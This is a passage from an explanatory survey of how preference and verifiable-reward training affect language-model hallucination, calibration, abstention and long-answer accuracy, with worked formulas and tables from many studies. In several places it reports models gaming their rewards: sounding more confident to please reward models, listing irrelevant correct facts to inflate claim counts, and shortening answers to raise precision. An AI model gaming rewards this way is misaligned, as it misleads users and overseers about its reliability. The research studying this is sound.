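The formula for the best possible model under a given reward shows how this can happen. Suppose that, on some class of questions, a calibrated SFT model gives one answer a probability of 60% and its rival 40%, so the first answer is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, from 1.5 to about 11. The model now gives the first answer a probability of 92%, although that answer is still right 60% of the time.

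Li and colleagues observed this kind of narrowing. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model chooses between at each step, on the models' own output. For Llama-7B, it fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT, then to 5.72 after PPO or 5.94 after DPO. Their prompts came from a toxicity test, so the figures show a general loss of variety rather than overconfidence about facts in particular.

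This kind of overconfidence may be easy to correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's preference-trained models looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem. A temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At 2.5, a 95% probability on one of two options becomes 76%. Since the same temperature worked across their tests, the training had evidently inflated the models' confidence but still left it higher for reliable answers than for unreliable ones.

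Chatbot users see only what the model writes, not these probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that when preference-trained models stated their confidence in words or numbers, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the underlying probability. But preference training can distort stated confidence too. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models tend to favour answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. A language model trained against such a reward model can raise its score by sounding more confident.

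### When guessing pays

Whether a model should guess depends on how the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions compare. Let $R$ be the score for a right answer, $W$ the score for a wrong but plausible one and $A$ the score for an abstention, with $R$ greater than $W$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $pR+(1-p)W$ on average. Answering beats abstaining when

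$$pR+(1-p)W>A,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

With $R=1$, $A=0.5$ and $W=0.2$, the threshold is $0.3/0.8=0.375$, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 37.5%. If $W$ rises to 0.6, the threshold is negative and the model should always guess.

In preference training, the reward for a wrong answer, $W$, depends largely on whether the judge notices the error. A judge who checks the facts may rate a false birthplace below "I don't know", but one who doesn't may rate it almost as highly as the true one, because the two answers look alike. Ratings of the second kind teach the model to guess, even though the judge didn't intend to reward false answers.

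The KL penalty softens the threshold. For questions that the model can't tell apart, the best model under the penalised objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{answer})}{\pi^*(\text{abstain})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{abstain})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{pR+(1-p)W-A}{\beta}\right)$$

If $W=0.2$ again, with $p=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, answering scores 0.6 on average, which is 0.1 more than abstaining. Training therefore multiplies the odds of answering by $e$, about 2.7. A model that answered half of these questions before training would answer 73% afterwards.

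Kalai and colleagues apply the same logic to benchmarks. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which makes the threshold 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions, deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for an abstention. The formula then gives a threshold of $t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, and for $t=0.9$ it is 9, the penalty that Wei and colleagues tried on SimpleQA.

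In their account, the errors begin in pretraining. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they argue, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but the scoring gives developers little reason to do this.

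One objection is that benchmarks score finished models and do not normally supply the training reward. The argument therefore also assumes that developers choose data and training methods that raise benchmark scores, which is plausible but isn't established by the mathematics. Another objection is that changing the benchmarks might not be enough. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* (2025) that people would abandon a chatbot that declined even 30% of their questions. If he is right, users would still put a low value on $A$.

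Many errors may also involve facts the model knows, rather than guesses. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models 2,500 reasoning problems. When a model made a factual error partway through, they asked it about that fact separately. Nearly 70% of the faulty solutions contained errors on facts that the model got right when asked separately. For the model without extended reasoning, these cases made up 22.8% of all its solutions, and true gaps in knowledge only 3.8%. A reward for abstaining would do little to prevent such errors unless the model's confidence also dropped when it made them. The problems required long reasoning, though, so gaps in knowledge probably matter much more on a test like SimpleQA.

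### Rewarding "I don't know"

Several groups have changed the reward so that abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer. Their methods are a form of verifiable-reward training, since they grade each answer against a reference instead of comparing two answers. They still usefully test the threshold argument, because the developers choose $R$, $W$ and $A$ themselves.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. The paper reports that this reduced hallucination by 28.9% across four benchmarks, compared with a plain right-or-wrong reward.

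Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a gentler version that gives a reward of 1 for an exact match, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Refusing therefore earns more on average than answering only when the model has less than a 10% chance of being right. They trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, which had both already had reasoning training, on short trivia questions, maths problems and questions that need long answers. A quarter of the maths problems had no solution.

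The paper compared three versions of the reward for long answers. One checked only the final answer, one checked every claim in the model's chain of reasoning, and one checked a summary of that reasoning. Checking the whole chain took a lot of resources and gave uneven results, so the paper's main results leave out that version. The table gives results for the version that checked the summary. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the number of right answers divided by the total number of right and wrong answers.

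| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Right per attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, TriviaQA | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% | 37% → 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% | 34% → 61% |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% | 4% → 13% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% | 4% → 12% |

Both models' accuracy on the SimpleQA questions they attempted rose from about 4% before training to 12–13% after it, just above the 10% at which answering starts to score better than declining. This is about what the formula predicts for a model that has learned to decline its worst guesses. The TriviaQA results are better, but the training questions also came from TriviaQA, so SimpleQA is the stronger test of whether the models decline their worst guesses on new questions.

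The models learned to be cautious faster than they learned facts. On TriviaQA, MiMo's hallucination rate dropped early in training and levelled off before its accuracy began to climb steadily. Wang and colleagues say that models learn to refuse quickly.

A model that refuses more will also decline some questions it could have answered. In the version that checked only final answers, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its right answers also fell by about three-quarters, from 2.7% to 0.7%. Its total reward still rose. Per 100 questions, the model lost 2 points from right answers and gained about 6.8 from some 68 extra refusals. With wrong answers still earning nothing, the total would have fallen only if a right answer earned more than about 34 times as much as a refusal.

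Tests that contain only unanswerable questions can't detect this drawback. On one set of unsolvable maths problems, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 5.5% to 74.2% with the summary and 78.1% without it, but a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. On solvable competition problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 62.5% to 55.0% without the summary and held steady with it. Wang and colleagues suspect the drop occurred because their training data was of lower quality than Qwen3's original training data. Refusals of solvable problems could also have contributed.

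Another option is to let the model answer and reward it for stating how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, then subtracts $(q-c)^2$ from the usual reward, where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if the stated confidence is 0.9, but only 0.01 if it is 0.1. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The paper reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. With this method the model doesn't wrongly decline questions, but the reader has to notice the stated confidence.

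### Reasoning models and verifiable rewards

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and many learn to do this through verifiable-reward training. That is different from preference training, so higher hallucination rates in reasoning models would not be evidence that preference training causes hallucination. The two kinds of training are easy to confuse because they use similar algorithms and many released models have had both.

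In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that this kind of training increases hallucination. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% truthfully. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, where the model picks the correct one of two answers, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

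OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is an exception in the paper's own results. It beat GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests, scoring 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA. The largest gaps come from models that were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 6.9% on TruthfulQA, against 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek made the distilled model by using SFT to train a mathematics-specialised version of Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs. It also scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing would give about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests a cause other than ignorance, such as answers in a form the grader couldn't use.

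Li and Ng also offer a theory of why right-or-wrong rewards might cause hallucination. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p$. On a hard question, where $p$ is small, most attempts receive no reward and a rare success produces a large update. The size of the noise relative to the average update is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$. They add that a model which always gives the same wrong answer receives no reward and therefore no push to change. Both points explain why training may fail to correct errors on hard questions, but neither shows that it adds new ones. To argue that it does, Li and Ng claim that the model has to keep its outputs varied to find answers that earn a reward, and that this raises the risk of hallucination. But Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite studies in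 which basic reinforcement learning made outputs much less varied.

Their remedy, FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation), checks the reasoning as well as the answer:

1. The model answers a question for which the trainers hold relevant passages from Wikipedia.
2. A classifier, Vectara's HHEM, compares each sentence of the reasoning with those passages. A sentence gets 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise.
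3. The total reward is the score for the final answer plus the average of the sentence scores.
4. If an answer does better than the others in its group, training makes its sentences more likely, except for those that the passages contradict, which it makes less likely. If an answer does worse, training still encourages the sentences that the passages support.

Starting from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4% and accuracy on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%.

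A later rerun casts more doubt on the diagnosis than on the remedy. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* trained three small models on the same mix of maths and factual questions, once with plain GRPO and once with FSPO. Plain GRPO, which doesn't check the reasoning, improved all nine hallucination scores (three models on three tests). For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 35.5% to 40.3% on TruthfulQA. FSPO scored higher than plain GRPO on six of the nine and lower on the other three. This experiment tests the same models before and after training, so it is better evidence about the effect of the reward than a comparison of separately built models. It doesn't show the effect of training on maths alone, because some of the rewards were for correct facts.

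Hu, Gu and colleagues treat the question as unsettled. Their survey contrasts Li and Ng's findings with *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that SFT followed by verifiable rewards can reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. The evidence that right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention is more consistent, as the threshold formula would predict. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that standard training of this kind could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. A model that stops declining questions it doesn't know the answer to can therefore give more correct answers after training and also more false ones.

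OpenAI's figures for its reasoning models show a similar pattern. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports that o3 had a higher accuracy than the earlier o1 (59% against 47%) but also a higher hallucination rate (33% against 16%). OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall. Because both are reasoning models, the comparison can't show the effect of reasoning training itself. The tendency to guess also seems reversible. Song, Shi and Zhao found that making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, and rewarding responses that identified them as unanswerable, restored much of the lost refusal behaviour with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

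## What does preference training do to long factual answers?

A model can only answer or abstain on a short question, but in a longer answer, such as a biography, it can also choose which facts to include. Preference training can therefore change the number of errors in a long answer by changing how often the model's claims are wrong or how many claims it makes. Counting correct and wrong claims separately helps tell these effects apart. If wrong claims fall while correct claims hold steady, the model has become more accurate, but if both fall, it is saying less.

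### More detail and more errors

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, made these counts for Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023. They ran SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written responses, then DPO on 18,454 general preference pairs. To create the pairs, the SFT model generated four responses to each of about 20,000 new instructions and scored its own responses from 1 to 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not for accuracy. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to an instruction formed a pair.

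They tested the models on 183 biographies, 241 factual requests from AlpacaEval and 141 requests from FAVA, another set of questions that call for detailed knowledge. FActScore checked the claims against Wikipedia. Each cell in the table gives the claim precision, then the average numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer. The win rate is how often an automated judge preferred a model's AlpacaEval answers to those of the model in the second row, which therefore scores 50%.

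| Training | Biographies | FAVA | AlpacaEval factual requests | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.7% (21.1 / 26.8) | 54.4% (21.2 / 25.8) | 38.6% (16.7 / 29.0) | 27.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on general pairs | 42.3% (24.6 / 35.0) | 52.9% (28.1 / 26.8) | 41.6% (22.9 / 34.6) | 50.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on factuality pairs | 47.1% (19.8 / 23.9) | 57.9% (20.0 / 15.9) | 48.2% (17.5 / 19.0) | 40.8% |
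| SFT, then DPO on both | 44.9% (23.7 / 30.3) | 56.4% (27.1 / 23.3) | 45.0% (23.1 / 28.7) | 51.7% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5% (19.9 / 19.5) | 54.2% (19.3 / 22.4) | 41.4% (18.3 / 27.7) | 29.1% |
| Factuality-aware SFT, then DPO on both | 47.9% (25.9 / 28.5) | 58.9% (29.0 / 22.2) | 48.7% (24.1 / 25.5) | 51.2% |

DPO on general pairs increased the number of wrong claims on all three tests. Claim precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3% on biographies but rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on the AlpacaEval requests, even though each AlpacaEval answer contained on average 5.6 more wrong claims.

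An answer can become more precise and contain more errors because precision depends on the mix of claims. Suppose that an answer has $S$ correct and $U$ wrong claims, and that training adds $\Delta S$ correct and $\Delta U$ wrong ones. Precision rises when

$$\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta S+\Delta U}>\frac{S}{S+U}$$

The share of correct claims rises if the added claims are more reliable than the original ones. Training added about 12 claims per answer on both tests. On the AlpacaEval requests, about 53% of the net addition was correct, compared with 37% of the original claims. On biographies, only 30% of the net addition was correct, compared with 44% of the original claims. The new AlpacaEval answers are better for looking up a single fact, but someone who relies on the whole answer will encounter more errors.

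The FAVA result depends on how precision is averaged. Answers gained an average of 6.9 correct claims and 1.0 wrong one, yet the reported precision fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. This is because FActScore averages over answers, so an answer with three claims counts as much as one with fifty. When all the claims are pooled, precision rises from 45% to 51%.

Average answer length also rose, by 22% on biographies (from 1,221 to 1,494), 64% on the AlpacaEval requests (from 969 to 1,586) and 69% on FAVA (from 912 to 1,540). *FLAME* gives no unit for these lengths. The number of claims rose by only 17–26%, so much of the extra text on AlpacaEval and FAVA didn't add claims that FActScore could count. Lin and colleagues attribute the extra errors to a reward that favours long, detailed responses.

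They found a similar pattern in Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on its own preference data. It had the highest win rate of any model they tested, at 66.2%, but made 43.6 wrong claims per biography. Its SFT data was different too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

### Choosing the more accurate answer

To build factuality preference pairs, Lin and colleagues used the same sampled responses but ranked them differently:

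1. The SFT model says whether an instruction calls for factual knowledge from Wikipedia. Instructions that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, produce no factuality pairs.
2. A small language model splits each response into separate claims.
3. Another small model checks each claim against ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. The response's score is the share of claims that pass.
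4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, unless their general quality scores differ by more than 0.5.

This produced 3,315 pairs, but the labels were noisy. The checker's ranking of responses by number of errors had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with the human ranking. Ignoring ties, that means the checker put two responses in the same order as people about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

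Even so, DPO on these pairs alone raised precision on all three tests. On the AlpacaEval requests, wrong claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0 per answer while correct claims rose slightly. The FAVA result was similar, with 9.9 fewer wrong claims and 1.2 fewer correct ones. On biographies, the improvement came partly from saying less, since the model dropped 2.9 wrong claims and 1.3 correct ones. Answers on AlpacaEval and FAVA grew by about a fifth, so shorter text doesn't explain the gains there.

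The model trained on factuality pairs followed instructions less well than the one trained on general pairs. Its win rate was 40.8%, compared with 50% for the general-pair model and 27.1% for the SFT model. The smaller number of factuality pairs may explain part of the gap. Every DPO run took 500 steps with 64 pairs in each, so training used each factuality pair nearly ten times and each general pair fewer than twice.

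Training on an even mix of both kinds of pair removed this drawback. The win rate was 51.7%, and precision on every test was higher than with general pairs alone. But the model still made more wrong claims on biographies than the SFT model did (30.3 against 26.8).

The full *FLAME* recipe also changes the SFT stage. For the 1,013 instructions that call for facts, it replaces the human-written responses with responses sampled from the pretrained model. The model trained with the full recipe made 6.5 fewer wrong claims and 1.3 more correct claims per biography than the model trained with ordinary SFT and general preference pairs, with no loss in win rate.

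The improvement on biographies came mostly from the new SFT stage, which raised precision to 49.5%. DPO on the mixed pairs then lowered precision to 47.9% and raised wrong claims per biography from 19.5 to 28.5. On the other two tests, the same DPO stage added 5.8 and 9.7 correct claims per answer, while wrong claims fell slightly. Preference training in the full recipe therefore made the model more accurate on general factual requests and less accurate on biographies. Lin and colleagues also note that none of their trained models beat the pretrained model on biographies. When shown five examples, the pretrained model reached 53.1% precision, with 13.5 wrong claims per biography.

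The averages don't show the difference between famous and obscure subjects. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the model trained on general pairs wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the *FLAME* model wrote a shorter biography. For the well-known actor Ji Sung, all the models gave detailed and mostly correct answers.

### Why more accurate examples made the model less accurate

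Lin and colleagues decided to use the model's own responses based on a pilot with Llama-2 7B, which they trained on biographies of 495 people and tested on 183 others. The pretrained model wrote some of the training biographies on its own and others with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The passages raised its precision from 39.1% to 55.4%.

| Training | Claim precision | Correct / wrong claims |
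|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model with examples) | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO preferring the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-assisted biographies to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

When the preferred answer was the more accurate of the model's own biographies, the trained model made fewer wrong claims and more correct ones. Precision dropped to 23.5% when the preferred answer was a biography written with the help of retrieval, even though those biographies were much more accurate than the model's own.

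Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages contained facts the model didn't know. For example, a training biography might give the birthplace of an obscure chemist. The model can't infer that birthplace from anything it has stored, but it can learn that a good biography states one. At test time, it would then supply a birthplace for people it knows nothing about.

The pilot doesn't prove this, because it changed two things at once. In the retrieval-assisted pairs, the winner and loser always came from different sources, so DPO could reduce its loss by exaggerating any difference between them, including style. When both biographies came from the same model, accuracy was one of the few consistent differences. A learned preference for more claims is unlikely to be the explanation, though. On the test set, retrieval-assisted biographies averaged fewer claims than the model's own (34.5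 versus 36.4), but the model trained to prefer them averaged 47.6. A cleaner test would use retrieval-assisted biographies that contain only facts the model can already state correctly without retrieval.

### Does training on unfamiliar facts teach a model to invent?

Controlled experiments on short answers offer more direct evidence. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that when a model meets an unfamiliar question, it falls back on the kind of response that it learned to give to unfamiliar training examples. They write this fallback as

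$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\mathrm{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

$D_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of training examples that go beyond the pretrained model's knowledge, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target answer or reward, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P$ is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. The fallback $P_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the choice of $P$ with the lowest loss over all the unfamiliar examples together.

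They tested this by training Llama-2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, they were always B or C. Both models answered familiar test questions normally. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards guessing evenly among all four options, and the second towards guessing evenly between B and C. The training sets differed only in the unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference in guessing.

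After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trivia questions with the true answer as every target, the model gave wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. Changing the targets for unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know" taught it to abstain on such questions. When the same number of "I don't know" targets weren't matched to unfamiliar questions, the model abstained at a similar rate however familiar the question was.

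PPO gave the same pattern. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when abstaining scored 0. The threshold formula for short answers predicts this, since answering is worthwhile above a 0% chance of being right in the first case and above 60% in the second.

These results support the explanation in *FLAME*, but they also show that the effect of unfamiliar questions depends on what the training rewards. A model learns to make up details if training rewards specific answers to these questions, and to be cautious if it rewards caution. The evidence is still indirect, because Kang and colleagues used SFT and PPO, whereas the collapse to 23.5% happened under DPO. In the pilot, SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies scored only 2.2 points lower than SFT on biographies the model wrote itself.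 The mechanism is therefore well supported, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole collapse.

Reward models can also be unreliable on unfamiliar topics. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which included true facts unfamiliar to Llama-2 7B. The reward model learned to give unfamiliar material high scores, and then overrated false claims. The researchers trained a second reward model on answers sampled from Llama-2 7B. Unfamiliar topics in those answers usually came with errors and low scores, so this "conservative" reward model learned to rate them lower.

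They then used each reward model for PPO on biographies and on plots of books and films. After SFT, 47% of the claims in biographies were true. PPO raised this to 53% with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Compared with SFT, PPO with the conservative model kept the average number of true claims the same or raised it, and sharply reduced the number of false ones.

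On the least familiar topics, the model did become vaguer. The SFT model described the old puppet show *Sam and Friends* as being about a yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. After PPO with the conservative reward model, it described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

### Factuality tuning before FLAME

The successful DPO run in the pilot followed a method from the previous year. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten biographies of each person from the model and scored each one with FActScore. They then ran DPO on all 45 possible pairs, with the higher-scoring biography in each pair as the winner. They did the same with six answers to each medical question.

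The study also tested a way to rank answers without any reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama-1 7B answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those 20 answers that matched the most common one, on the assumption that a model is more consistent about things it knows. The table shows correct and wrong claims per answer for Llama-2 7B.

| Training | Biographies | Medical answers |
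|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by model confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

With FActScore as the judge, the model made fewer wrong claims and more correct ones on both tasks. With confidence as the judge, wrong claims also fell, but correct ones fell by 3–7%, so that version mostly became more accurate but also said slightly less. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu and colleagues later applied a similar idea to reasoning by rewarding steps that agreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

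Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to pick the preferred answers for training and to measure the results, so they had people check a sample of answers from Llama-1 7B. For biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as measured by FActScore. For medical answers, it rose by 18 points, but FActScore overstated the gain at 27 points.

These gains come from a narrow setting. The models were small, and the training and test questions had the same form. The subjects were also well known, so the model had probably already learned many of the relevant facts. Tuning also changed the writing. GPT-4 rated the tuned model's text as less conversational than the SFT model's in 31 of 40 samples from Llama-1, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Tian and colleagues didn't measure general instruction-following, which *FLAME* later found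 that factuality tuning can weaken.

The method also worked on Llama-2-Chat 7B, which had already had general preference training. DPO on FActScore pairs cut its wrong claims per biography from 6.4 to 4.1, while correct claims rose from 19.0 to 19.9. On medical answers, however, wrong and correct claims both fell slightly.

### Rewarding individual claims

DPO trains a model to prefer one whole answer over another, even if the preferred answer also contains errors. Newer methods check the model's claims against retrieved text during training and use the results as the reward. These methods are closer to verifiable-reward training because they use no preference judgements about accuracy. The same trade-off between accuracy and brevity still applies.

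*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RLFH. The model splits its own answer into claims, compares each with Wikipedia and rates how informative it is. PPO then applies a reward or penalty at the point in the text where each claim ends. A separate reward for informative sentences discourages the model from scoring well by saying almost nothing. The training questions came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Both models below had already been instruction-trained.

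| Model and test | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Prompts answered | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 99% → 100% | 65% → 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84% → 79% | 49% → 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 93% → 90% | 63% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biographies | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73% → 59% | 47% → 52% |

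After preference training, Llama made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones on HotpotQA. Qwen gave less information on both tests. On biographies, both models also declined more requests, which can raise precision even if the remaining answers don't improve.

If precision is averaged over answered prompts, as in FActScore, a rough calculation suggests that Qwen's whole gain could come from writing fewer biographies. The biographies it stopped writing would need to have had a precision of about 23% before training, which is plausible for obscure people. Llama's precision rose to 56%, but removing its dropped biographies would have raised it only to about 52%, even if every claim in them had been wrong. At least some of Llama's gain must therefore come from better answers.

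The choice of checker also affects how much the model writes. When Wen and colleagues replaced Llama's self-checking with a fixed outside model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, correct claims per biography fell from 17.6 to 5.7 and wrong ones from 12.5 to 2.6. Precision rose to 52%, but the biographies lost most of their content. They also tried the 2023 DPO method on Llama-3.1-8B and got a much smaller gain than in the original experiments. Precision on biographies rose by about 2 points, and the number of wrong claims barely changed.

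Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for precision learned to write much shorter answers. Rewarding the number of correct facts as well creates another loophole. In an early run, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law instead of facts about him. Their final reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ therefore has three parts:

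$$R(y\mid x)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[y\succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

$T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that a web search supports. The first term is close to claim precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and general quality count.

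The greater the weight on detail, $\lambda$, the more doubtful a claim can be and still be worth including. If an answer has 40 supported claims out of 50 and $\lambda=0$, another claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is above 78%. The threshold falls to 70% with $\lambda=0.1$ and to 35% with $\lambda=1$. (These weights are invented for illustration.) A heavy reward for detail would bring back the incentive to guess.

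Chen and colleagues report that across six tests of long answers, precision rose by 23.1 percentage points on average and the number of supported claims by 23%, with no loss in general helpfulness. Because supported claims increased, the model didn't improve its precision just by saying less. But training and evaluation used versions of the same checker, VeriScore, so part of the gain could come from learning what that checker accepts.

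Chen and colleagues also trained a DPO model for comparison. DPO, too, can learn to prefer short answers, because more accurate answers leave out false statements and so tend to be shorter. To counter this, the researchers kept only pairs of answers that differed in length by no more than about 10%.

Another way to preserve coverage is to reward the model for including facts it can already state. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of verified facts that the original model can express, along with a reward model for truthfulness. This avoids slow web searches during training and fits the findings on unfamiliar knowledge, since the target is what the model already knows rather than everything in an encyclopaedia.

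*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a simpler, binary reward as a baseline, with retrieval-based verification giving the whole answer one of two scores. Such a reward could strongly favour short answers. If an answer passes only when every claim is right, a model with independent errors in 5% of its claims would pass with 36% of its 20-claim answers and 77% of its five-claim answers. The model could therefore raise its pass rate by writing shorter answers, without becoming more accurate, although the KL penalty would limit how far it could shorten them.

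## Does preference training make summaries more faithful to their source?

A model writing a summary has the facts in front of it, so its faithfulness errors have less to do with gaps in knowledge than with habits, such as adding background that the document doesn't mention. Training on general preference pairs has produced summaries that people like better, with mixed results for faithfulness. Training that specifically favours summaries the source supports has improved faithfulness more clearly, though partly by making summaries vaguer, shorter or closer to the source's wording.

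### Learning from comparisons of Reddit summaries

OpenAI tried the InstructGPT method on summaries before applying it to general requests. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used 123,169 Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They ran SFT on those summaries, collected about 65,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then ran PPO against it on models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

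Labellers first read each of two summaries without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. They then compared the summaries with the post in view and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Their instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, and told them to give more weight to the qualities listed earlier, so accuracy counted less than capturing the essence of the post and being easy to read.

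One comparison shows how preference training could favour the less faithful summary. A woman posted that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, because her mother had left when she was 14 and she feared crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never says. The other said only that she thought she would cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example because it was hard, so it doesn't show how often labellers made such choices.

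People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the ones written by the Reddit posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model did even better, but the greater length of its summaries accounted for about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

### Did accuracy improve too?

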